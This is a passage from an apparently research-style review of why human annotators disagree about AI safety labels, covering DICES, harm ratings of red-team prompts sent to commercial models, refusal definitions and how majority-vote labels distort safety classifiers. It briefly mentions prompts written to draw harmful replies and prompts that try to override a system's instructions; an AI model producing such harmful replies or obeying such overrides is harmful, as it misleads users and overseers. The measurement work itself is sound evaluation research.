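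The examples show that some raters held these readings, but not how many. They also don't explain most of the gap between the crowd and the experts. In all three patterns, raters said "unsafe" when the experts said "safe", but when the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts, it was usually the majority that said "safe" and the experts who said "unsafe". Explaining those cases would require looking at the rules that the experts had and most raters lacked.

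Oesterling and colleagues also learned rule lists for demographic groups from each group's majority vote. The Millennials' list had a rule, absent for older raters, that matched a conversation in which the user argues that the Earth is flat. The chatbot answers kindly and then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters found this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. College-educated raters tagged it unsafe, and those with no more than a high school education tagged it safe.

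To check that such rules reflect real differences, the researchers calculated how much of the disagreement between groups A and B they account for:

contribution = (conversations that only A calls unsafe and that only A's own rules flag) / (conversations that only A calls unsafe)

A value of 1 means that A's own rules cover every conversation that A calls unsafe and B calls safe. The rules generally covered conversations the groups disagreed on, but the value was often low when the researchers compared White raters with others. In those cases, those rules mostly redescribed conversations that both groups considered unsafe. A high value may be partly due to overfitting, because there are only 350 conversations and two groups' majorities differ on only some of them.

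### Which raters disagree

Homan and colleagues approached DICES from the other side and studied the raters instead of the text. They combined both parts of the dataset, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 ratings. Their Bayesian multilevel models give every rating a hidden score:

score = rater's strictness + conversation's riskiness + effects of the rater's demographic group + noise

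Two cut-off points divide the score into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". This resembles the threshold model for borderline items, in which there is no right tag and raters differ mainly in how much they need to see before they object. In the basic version, a strict rater is stricter by the same amount on every conversation, so the model cannot represent two raters who object to different things.

When Homan and colleagues held everything else constant, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but the combination did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to tag a conversation "safe". East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to tag one "unsafe", although the data include only 24 raters of either gender in the "Asian" category. Age had a clearer effect, but its direction is uncertain from the paper. They write that each older age group gave about 35%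 fewer "safe" ratings, but caption their graph as showing that "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

Of the 23 Black raters, 70% tagged the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence of a difference between the groups if the researchers had chosen the conversation in advance. But they chose it as an illustration from a large dataset, where a few gaps of that size would arise by chance.

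Personal differences seem to matter more than combinations of demographic traits. Homan and colleagues compared several models on the roughly half of conversations for which experts had rated the severity of harm. They scored each model by its error in predicting ratings held back from the fit. Letting race interact with the other traits reduced the error score from 53,107 to 53,095. Letting each rater respond to severity differently reduced it to 53,028. This could happen because people of the same age, race and gender often mean different things by "unsafe", or because some raters paid less attention to severity.

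*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a neural network called DiADEM. The network takes the conversation and the rater's demographic traits as input and learns how much weight to give each trait. Training penalises it for errors in predicting how divided the raters are about an item. On DICES, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the real disagreement, and race and age received the most weight. Language models prompted to predict the disagreement did much worse, even when they reasoned step by step.

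A correlation of 0.75 means the predictions account for a little over half of the variation in rater disagreement across conversations. A team could use such a model to decide which conversations need more raters, but the model does not show why raters disagree. A conversation may divide raters by age because the groups have different values, or because one group more often judges the whole exchange.

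### Disputes between neighbouring grades

Many teams collect harm labels on a scale with several grades. Annotators who differ by only one grade may agree about what harm is and differ slightly about how much of it they see, or they may mean different things by "harm". The difference changes a safe-or-unsafe tag only when the cutoff falls between the two grades.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, report one of the largest sets of such labels. Their company, Appen, had 26 specialists write 726 prompts intended to obtain harmful replies, half of them with images. It sent the prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors. Annotators gave 82,256 ratings of the replies, from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful". In the second round, 12 annotators gave 34,848 ratings of 2,904 replies, which is exactly the number there would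 be if every annotator rated every reply. If they did, this round would be as suitable for annotator models as DICES, with eight times as many items.

Ford and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The third is calculated from its counts.

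| Model that wrote the replies | α | Ratings above "not at all harmful" | Share of those that are "mildly harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen Omni | 0.91 | 34% | 21% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.86 | 39% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.69 | 62% | 14% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.62 | 55% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 19% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.28 | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 27% | 52% |

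Annotators agreed least about the three models for which about half of the harmful ratings were only "mildly harmful". GPT-4o's harmful replies were usually bad enough for everyone to notice, while the harm in GPT-5's was more often slight and harder to agree on. The three models still score above 0.92 on Gwet's AC2, a measure designed for skewed data, because annotators rarely differed by more than one grade. If newer models produce less blatant harm and more slight harm, annotators may well agree less about their replies even as the models improve.

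Across all the models, annotators disagreed most often about whether a reply was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". Ford and colleagues take this as a sign of broad agreement, without "fundamental interpretive differences". But the attack success rates the paper reports for each model match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so the most common disagreement was about whether the attack succeeded.

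Even when annotators choose neighbouring grades, they may mean different things by "harmful". Some might rate every deflection of a hateful remark "mildly harmful" because they think deflecting tacitly accepts the remark, while others always choose "not at all harmful". The pooled counts would not show that the same people chose the same grade each time.

Similar doubts apply to prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked six students to judge what the user wanted and how harmful it was. They deliberately chose WildGuardMix prompts that classifiers were unsure about. The scale had four grades, with "safe" and "harmful" each split into "completely" and "uncertain". According to the paper, most disputes were between neighbouring grades "rather than across the safe/harmful boundary".

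When they reduced the four grades to two, however, kappa was only 0.55. If the two tags were about equally common, that means 77.5% agreement, so the two labels would differ in more than a fifth of pairs. Both descriptions can be true, because the boundary between the two tags falls between the neighbouring grades "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful".

The students' tags also differed from WildGuardMix's original ones on 27.5% of prompts. On 15.2% of all prompts, the students chose harmful where the dataset had safe, and on 12.3% they chose safe where it had harmful. Because the labels differed in both directions, a difference in strictness alone can't explain the disagreement. The instructions may be part of the reason, since the students had to look past any role-play or other disguise and identify the user's main goal.

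When annotators have only two labels to choose from, every disagreement is about whether a reply is harmful. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of how language models treat disabled people, had four annotators with relevant lived experience judge 525 replies, with two annotators per reply. They disagreed on 27.2% of the replies, and kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was lowest for replies that might express pity (0.09) or ignore a disability that mattered (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Advice to a blind cook to check an egg by touching the hot pan is plainly dangerous, but a reply that one person finds encouraging may seem pitying to another.

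Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, presumably across the six possible pairs of annotators. Each pair would have shared about 88 replies, giving each kappa a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the range is too wide to be chance. Annotators who used two senses would produce this pattern, but differences in strictness would also produce some of it. When the same four people rated the prompts from 1 to 5, their median ratings ran from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the harm categories almost identically. Kim and colleagues will not publish the individual annotations because they want to protect the annotators' privacy, so other researchers cannot fit a model to separate these explanations.

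A fifth person settled the 143 disputed replies and labelled 57 of these harmful. The share of harmful replies was 17.5% among those on which the annotators had agreed and 23.6% overall, so dropping the disputed replies would have made the models look safer.

### What counts as a refusal

"Refusal" has several reasonable readings, although it seems a simpler label than "harmful" because it concerns what the model did rather than how bad it was.

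Ford and colleagues asked annotators to flag "default refusals", in which the model declined entirely to answer. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, which reports the first round of the same project, describes them as replies that decline to engage with the prompt in any way. But one could equally call a reply a refusal if it states that the model will not help, or if it withholds what the user asked for. Suppose that a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account. The three readings apply to five possible replies as follows:

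| Reply | Declines entirely | States that it will not help | Withholds what the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal: says that it can't help with this | yes | yes | yes |
| Deflection: asks how the user gets on with the neighbour | unclear | no | yes |
| Partial answer: explains in general terms how accounts get hacked | no | no | partly |
| Safe alternative: suggests talking to the neighbour | no | no | yes |
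| Declines, then complies: says that it can't help, then explains how | no | yes | no |

The readings give the same label only to the explicit refusal. The deflection is hard to label even under the strictest reading, because the chatbot neither answered nor declined. Oesterling and colleagues treat refusing and changing the subject as separate concepts, so a deflection is not a refusal in their scheme. They also note that both should count as safe in DICES, so the distinction does not matter for the experts' safety labels, but it does for the raters who found deflections unsafe.

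The last row shows how the order of the questions can decide the tag. Appen's annotators could flag a default refusal only after rating the reply "not at all harmful", so they could not flag a reply that opens with an apology and then gives harmful instructions. An annotator with a separate refusal tag might well choose "refusal" for the same reply after reading the first sentence.

Agreement can be high despite these differences. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, 600 are plain answers, 300 are explicit refusals and 25 belong to each of the other four kinds. Ana tags a reply "refusal" if it states that the model will not help. Ben uses the tag if the reply withholds what the user asked for, and he counts partial answers as answers. Both apply their rules without error. They disagree on every deflection, every safe alternative and every reply that declines and then complies, which is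 75 replies in all. They still agree on 92.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.83, and most teams would be happy with those figures.

In the invented dataset, "refusal" is in one respect easier for an annotator model than "unsafe", because Ana and Ben each tag replies that the other does not. Ben tags deflections, and Ana tags replies that decline and then comply. A difference in strictness could not produce both patterns. A latent class model could separate the two readings if the dataset had enough annotators of each kind and enough of these replies.

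Different readings may also explain why the text of Appen's study doesn't match its counts. Ford and colleagues write that the Claude models appeared safest because they had the highest rates of default refusal in both rounds. But annotators flagged 63% of the ratings of GPT-4o's replies as default refusals, and only 13% of those for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the second round, the figures were 40% for Qwen Omni and about 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

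Perhaps Claude often declined politely, explained why and offered something else. Annotators might not have flagged such replies as default refusals, while the researchers might still have thought of them as refusals when they wrote up the results. Alternatively, the model names in the counts might have been mixed up. If the counts are right, they also weaken Van Doren and Ford's explanation that agreement about Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low because of its many default refusals. GPT-4o's rate of default refusals was nearly five times Claude's, and annotators agreed about its replies more than about any other model's.

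## Telling unclear instructions from different values

When a fitted model finds two truth groups, the team still has to work out whether unclear instructions or different values caused the split, because each cause needs a different remedy.

### Two causes, one pattern of tags

Apart from careless mistakes, an annotator's label depends on the item, how the annotator reads the instructions, and what the annotator considers harmful. When two annotators disagree, the cause is policy ambiguity if the instructions permit both readings and the annotators would agree under a shared reading. It is value pluralism if they would still disagree under a shared reading.

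Whether a disagreement comes from unclear instructions or different values can depend on which reading of the instructions the annotators are asked to share. Suppose Ana judges only replies, Ben judges whole conversations, and only Ben thinks that insulting a politician is harmful. A user insults a politician and gets a bland reply, which Ana tags "safe" and Ben tags "unsafe". If the team tells both to judge only the reply, they agree, but if it tells both to judge the whole conversation, they still disagree because their values differ.

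A truth-group model cannot tell unclear instructions from different values because it uses only the tags. In the invented dataset, three annotators in ten tag the disputed conversations "unsafe" because they read the tag differently. Suppose instead that the instructions clearly ask whether anyone in the conversation, user or system, does something wrong. All ten annotators read this the same way, but seven think asking for harmful help is acceptable as long as nobody provides it, and three think asking is wrong in itself. The tags would be the same, and so would the two groups and the 5% error rates. Adding more annotators or conversations would not help the model distinguish the two causes.

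Clarifying a rule can also require a choice between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy asking for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Annotators might disagree about a reply that argues for abolishing inheritance tax, because some think it promotes freedom and others think it undermines equality. The wording is vague, but anyone who clarifies it has to rank freedom against equality.

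Careful drafting does not remove all ambiguity, because even a well-formed rule can be interpreted differently in different contexts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore distinguishes ambiguity that arises when people write a rule from ambiguity that arises when they apply it.

### Rewriting the rule

The most direct test is to rewrite the instruction and have the same annotators label the same conversations again. Disagreement caused by unclear wording should shrink. Disagreement caused by different values may persist, but it may also disappear from the labels because annotators reluctantly follow a rule they think is wrong.

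A second question can reveal reluctant compliance. Suppose the team in the invented dataset tells everyone to judge only the reply. It then asks whether each disputed conversation breaks the rule and whether the rule ought to cover it. These are the shares of "yes" answers to expect from the three annotators who used to tag such conversations "unsafe":

| Cause of the split | Does it break the rule? | Should the rule cover it? |
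|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5% | 5% |
| Values, with open dissent | 95% | 95% |
| Values, with reluctant compliance | 5% | 95% |

Some annotators should relabel under the old instruction, to show how much labels change with time and practice alone. Continued disagreement under the new instruction is also weak evidence of different values if the annotators didn't read it or found it just as unclear.

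A hate speech experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) shows how much the question and instructions affect agreement between annotators. One group, asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. Another group, given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group given little instruction had a kappa of only 0.15, and its members disagreed on much the same posts as those in the first group.

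The guidelines clearly changed the tags, but they may not have changed anyone's opinion. The low agreement on personal feelings suggests that many people in the second group applied a standard they did not share. A team that looked only at the kappa of 0.78 could easily conclude that its annotators had the same values.

A short definition may achieve much less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of internet users. The definition moved users' opinions partly towards it, but reliability stayed very low. They concluded that raters need more detailed instructions. If raters still disagree after a one-paragraph rewrite of the instructions, unclear wording may therefore still be the cause.

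Ideally, one experiment would measure both causes. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes a design that gives annotators different definitions of the same kind of media bias and has them rate the same articles. The researchers also take account of annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender, and hypothesize that these matter less than the definition.

Many teams skip the comparison and assume that any disagreement left after a pilot is genuine. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the researchers revised their guidelines using about 50 pilot samples and then had five annotators label each item. They argue that unclear guidelines cannot be the main cause of the remaining disagreement, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. But a rule with two readings would split the annotators into two groups,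 so they would disagree without all five choosing different labels. A pilot of 50 samples also has a 36% chance of missing a kind of item that makes up 2% of the data.

### Definitions of 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much detailed definitions can improve the consistency of labels. Their team at Cisco wrote a "constitution" for each category of harm, with required elements, decision steps, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

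Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They labelled each conversation once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the full constitution. For each category, the sample contained 200 suspected cases and 1,000 that were probably harmless, and the researchers weighted the results to match normal traffic. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations, about whether someone intended harm:

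| Model | Harassment: paragraph | Harassment: constitution | Non-violent crime: paragraph | Non-violent crime: constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. Berlin and Swanda attribute the reductions to explicit exclusions, such as those for fiction without a real target and hostility aimed at the AI. The reductions are good evidence that wording caused much of the disagreement between models.

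However, some of the reduction may have come from models flagging fewer conversations. Under the harassment constitution, they should flag only unambiguous cases, and two models that each flag 2 of the same 1,000 conversations can disagree on at most 4. Raw disagreement is a poor measure for rare tags, as the example of Ana and Ben's kappa showed.

The comparison also covers only models. Four people labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, but they always had the full constitution. The study therefore does not show whether better wording would have reduced disagreement between people. It does show that people with the full text still disagreed more than models did. These are the numbers of conversations per 1,000 on which three raters were not unanimous about intent:

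| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two recurring failures. Some annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they did not flag a conversation as non-violent crime if another category seemed to fit better. Others reacted to alarming content without working through the decision steps, for example by flagging death threats that had no identifiable target.

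The cause is less clear in the case of a user who asked how to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but only one annotator in four flagged the request. Berlin and Swanda suggest that the others relied on an intuition that piracy "isn't really crime". That could be open dissent, but the annotators might also have forgotten the ruling or filed piracy under another category. Asking them would have helped to settle which explanation was right.

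The set contained about 100 similar requests. If they divided annotators in the same way, they could account for most of the roughly 118 conversations on which the three people disagreed about non-violent crime. The large gap between people and models in this category may therefore depend mostly on one ruling about how to label such requests.

Whether a departure from the rule is a failure also depends on whether the team wants to keep the rule. Berlin and Swanda count it as a failure when annotators flag political criticism of public figures. But the first harassment constitution excluded such criticism, which led to 26 missed cases on HarmBench, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. All four people had labelled 23 of the 26 cases as harassment. The team later revised the constitution, which reduced the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%. Where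 criticism ends and harassment begins is partly a choice of values, so the team could not settle it from the models' agreement with one another.

The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements when given the full constitutions. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The constitutions specify how cautiously to flag, with settings such as "high" and "moderate", but the models did not apply these settings consistently. Berlin and Swanda treat such disagreements as gaps in the specification, but they could equally mean that the wording had become clear enough to expose a difference in judgement.

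A team can sometimes avoid choosing between readings by splitting the tag. Each constitution has separate labels for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and content (harmful material anywhere in the conversation). In the invented dataset, a disputed conversation would be positive for intent and negative for content. Both groups of annotators could agree on those labels, and each user of the data could decide which one to act on. Splitting the tag would not help people who agree about what a user is attempting but disagree about whether it is harmful.

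### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Raters may also disagree because the item itself is unclear, in which case neither better rules nor a debate about values will help much. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate this cause from the others by asking each rater for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. Its disagreement score depends on how much they overlap:

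agreement of i with j = (share of i's range that lies inside j's) − (width of j's range)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is roughly the overlap expected if the ranges were placed at random. To calculate disagreement, Chen and Zhang add up each rater's agreement with the others, average over raters and reverse the sign. If one of two raters accepts 0.1 to 0.3 and the other accepts 0.7 to 0.9, the ambiguity and the disagreement are both 0.2, so the raters are sure but disagree. If the ranges are 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, the ambiguity is 0.6 and the disagreement is about −0.23, so both raters are unsure but largely compatible.

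Each score leads to a different remedy. For ambiguous items, the team adds context. For items with high disagreement, people discuss the item online and write a guideline that would settle similar cases, and the team adds that guideline to the instructions. One such guideline was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on 50 word pairs, rated for similarity, and 50 comments by Wikipedia editors, rated for toxicity. New raters saw the items unchanged, with context, or with the new guidelines. Among the most ambiguous 10% of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

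Each of these groups contained only five items, chosen for their extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement. But context did not significantly reduce disagreement, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Choosing a remedy for each item also lowered both average scores across all 50 items, but neither drop was statistically significant.

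Chen and Zhang use "ambiguity" to mean a rater's uncertainty about an item, not policy ambiguity. Their "disagreement" includes both policy ambiguity and value pluralism, so adding guidelines is a version of the rewriting test. Guidelines helped less with toxicity than with word similarity, and Chen and Zhang suspect that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve. Differences in values would explain this, but so would narrow or vague guidelines. Under one guideline, for example, "condescending" statements were likely to be toxic, but raters had to decide for themselves what was condescending.

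### Asking for reasons

Annotators' reasons can show whether they disagree because they understood the question differently or because they gave different answers to the same question. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs of texts, with at least ten for each pair. Forty-eight native English speakers judged whether, given the first text, the second was probably true, probably false or could be either, and explained their choices.

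In one pair, the first text was about pundits who agreed with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the second claimed that he had a very large following among pundits because of his view. Some annotators considered whether his following was large, and disagreed. Others took the large following for granted and considered whether his view was the reason for it. Annotators answered different questions for 28 of the 122 pairs. In safety labelling, annotators' reasons would point to policy ambiguity if they addressed different questions, and to value pluralism if they gave different answers to the same question.

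Annotators' reasons also show differences that their labels don't. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, about 13%, in which annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, a speaker was sick of winter because everything looked dead, and the second text was "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator called the second text false because the speaker was talking about winter, and another because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer.

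An annotator model that uses only tags treats these two annotators as agreeing. It would do the same for two DICES raters who tag a reply "unsafe" for different reasons. A team that checks only disputed items would miss such differences.

Revolt, a labelling system that Chang, Amershi and Kamar introduced in 2017, uses workers' disagreements and explanations to find unclear categories before anyone writes detailed guidelines. Workers first label the items, and those who disagree about an item explain their labels. Other workers then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. In a search for pictures of cats, one group might contain cartoon cats and another might contain pictures of a cat with a dog. The person who commissioned the labels then decides how to label each group. In the invented dataset, refused requests would probably form such a group. Revolt shows the team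 which groups need a decision, but not whether the workers disagreed over wording or values.

The main objection to asking for reasons is that people may not know them. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision and may make up a justification afterwards. They raise the same doubt about language models' written reasoning. That doubt weakens Berlin and Swanda's evidence on the remaining disagreements, since the provision a model cites may not be what determined its label. LiveNLI's explanations come from the people who chose the labels, which is better than asking someone else to guess, but this does not prove that the reasons caused the labels.

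In safety work, the reasons annotators give may also be biased towards the wording of the rule. They know that their job is to apply the rule, so someone who finds a reply repugnant may cite whichever clause seems to forbid it. Interpreting the reasons also introduces error. When Jiang and colleagues used annotators' explanations to sort the causes of disagreement, their results agreed poorly with an earlier classification by linguists (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30).

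A team can test an annotator's stated reason for a tag by editing the text. If the annotator objects to the user's request, the team can replace it with a harmless one and keep the reply. The annotator should then change the tag. If the tag stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Oesterling and colleagues used edited texts in a similar way to check their Annotator Policy Models.

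### Reviewing one's own labels

Annotators can also judge their own labels after a delay. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts of the same kind as those in LiveNLI and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names, and made 7,732 judgements.

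Annotators approved 88.6% of their own explained labels. Removing those they no longer approved raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators approved raised alpha to 0.69, although part of this increase comes from selecting labels that other annotators accept.

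The second round does not fully separate slips from changes of mind, because annotators reviewed their own labels alongside other people's arguments. In one pair, the first text said that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called the second text false because the first mentioned only cents. The annotator later rejected this explanation, though two colleagues accepted it. The annotator may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by another explanation, that the first text gave no upper limit.

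Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to compare two definitions of error. Under a shared truth, a label is wrong if it differs from the label whose explanations received the most approval. Under individual truths, a label is wrong if the annotator who gave it later rejects it. They then estimated how the odds of an error depended on the item and the annotator.

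Under a shared truth, the odds of an error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items as for others (95% interval 7.31 to 11.20). For a typical annotator, this raises the chance of an error from about 6% to about 35%. Under individual truths, the odds for ambiguous items were only 0.68 times those for others, so annotators seemed more likely to stand by their labels on the items they disagreed on.

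Both results follow partly from the definitions. Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one label valid. At most one of those labels can match the consensus, so the others tend to count as errors under a shared truth. An annotator's approval of their own label also counts towards making an item ambiguous, so annotators tend to reject their own labels less often on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the measure comes from the annotations and describe it as a diagnostic, not a cause. The odds ratio of 9 is therefore weak evidence of how well one could predict errors from the text alone.

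They also propose a test for whether annotators share one truth. It models the log-odds that judge k approves annotator i's label on item j:

log-odds = constant + annotator_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

The pair term is positive if judge k approves annotator i's labels more often than one would expect from the other terms. If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If there are individual truths, more should come from the people and from particular pairs of people who understand each other. These were the estimated variances:

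| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of annotator and judge | 0.23 |
| Annotator who chose the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the figures seem less decisive. In the paper's ideal case of individual truths, the variances for annotators and pairs are both much larger than the variance for items. In the data, both are much smaller. The largest variance is between judges, and differences in strictness could produce it even if everyone shared one truth. The pair variance is better evidence for individual truths, but the 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own labels, and people may favour their own reasoning.

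Individual truths would not necessarily reflect different values either. Chew and colleagues call the test evidence but "not a proof", because the same training or a shared shortcut may help two annotators understand each other well. Most sentences in VariErr are about matters such as newspaper prices, on which people can differ without disagreeing morally.

A team could apply the test to safety labels by running the second round before and after clarifying the rule. The clarification should reduce the pair variance that came from shared readings of the rule, but not the variance that came from shared values. This would work only if judges say whether they personally think a label is right, because a judge asked only whether it follows the rule might approve a label they disagree with.

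## Effects on training and testing safety classifiers

Many teams never find out why their annotators disagreed. They train and test safety classifiers on majority-vote labels, so a disagreement about what "unsafe" means affects both the training data and the test scores.

### What a majority vote teaches a classifier

Suppose a platform labels the invented dataset by drawing three annotators at random for each conversation, from a large pool in which 70% use the reply sense. Each annotator tags a disputed conversation (a harmful request with a safe reply) "unsafe" with probability 0.32. The majority tag is "unsafe" if at least two of the three agree on it:

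3 × 0.32² × 0.68 + 0.32³ = 0.209 + 0.033 = 0.242

About 24% of safe replies to harmful requests therefore enter the training data as "unsafe". For harmless conversations, where the tag rate is 5%, the same formula gives 0.7%. Disputed conversations make up 26% of the conversations that the majority labels unsafe. Collecting more tags helps only slowly. With five annotators per conversation, the 24% falls to 19%.

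The classifier is given the text but not which annotators the platform happened to draw, so its best estimate is that every disputed conversation has a 24% chance of being unsafe. With a 50% cutoff, it would still label them all safe. But a team that wants to miss fewer harmful replies may lower the cutoff to 20%, and the classifier would then flag every disputed conversation.

The classifier may also learn to associate the wording of refusals with the "unsafe" tag. In the invented dataset, phrases such as "I can't help with that" appear only after harmful requests, so conversations with a refusal are about 33 times as likely as harmless ones to have the tag. A classifier that learned this might rate a polite refusal of an innocent request as riskier than a helpful answer. If a developer used its scores as a reward, the chatbot would lose some reward for declining.

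Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with a more extreme mismatch. They used their annotators' tags for whole conversations to train a classifier of replies, so a refusal in an "unsafe" conversation counted as an unsafe reply. These are the F1 scores on the replies in two public test sets:

| Source of the reply labels for training | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training (the starting model) | 0.647 | 0.793 |
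| Tags for the whole conversation | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| Three language models' votes on the reply | 0.771 | 0.847 |

Training on tags with the wrong sense made the classifier perform worse than one with no safety training. Its scores on prompts changed by less than 0.05. All the human tags in this experiment were about the conversation. A minority of such tags should do less damage, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test a mixture.

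### One classifier, different scores

Mixed senses of "unsafe" also distort test scores. Suppose a classifier detects harmful replies perfectly and flags 20% of the invented dataset. If the test labels mark harmful conversations instead, 50% of the dataset is unsafe, so the classifier's recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags) is 20/50 = 40%. It misses the remaining unsafe conversations, which make up 30% of the dataset, so its accuracy is 70%.

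The conversation detector flags 50% of the dataset. Only 20% of the dataset is unsafe in the reply sense, so the detector's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) is 20/50 = 40%, and its accuracy is also 70%.

| Classifier | Measure | Against the reply sense | Against the conversation sense | Against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply detector | Accuracy | 100% | 70% | 92% |
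| | Precision | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| | Recall | 100% | 40% | 72% |
| Conversation detector | Accuracy | 70% | 100% | 77% |
| | Precision | 40% | 100% | 54% |
| | Recall | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Which classifier looks better depends on which sense of the label is used. Both mismatched pairs have an F1 score of 0.57, so a developer could not tell from that score alone whether a classifier flags too much or too little. When tested against the majority tags, even the perfect reply detector seems to miss 28% of unsafe conversations, and a team could waste a lot of effort trying to fix it.

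Real labels for prompts and replies can differ even more. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer about 6,000 prompts. The prompt's original label ("malicious" or "benign") matched the reply's label on only 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. At least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe, so a perfect detector of malicious prompts would have at most 7% precision if used to detect harmful replies. Some of the mismatch arises because two of the four source datasets used "malicious" for attempts to override a system's instructions.

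Mishra and colleagues also tested five existing classifiers against the reply labels. None had a precision above about 0.50. With the reply as part of the input, their F1 scores were between 0.11 and 0.60, and further training on reply labels raised them to between 0.65 and 0.81. Some of this gain may come from imitating one annotator, because a single language model labelled both the training and the test pairs. Two people who labelled the same 1,050 pairs also disagreed about the replies. One called 161 harmful and the other called 103 harmful.

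Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the Qwen Team, has a third output, "controversial", for content on which policies may differ. Its strict mode counts this output as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, out of 100, for both modes of the largest version:

| Test set of prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
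| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

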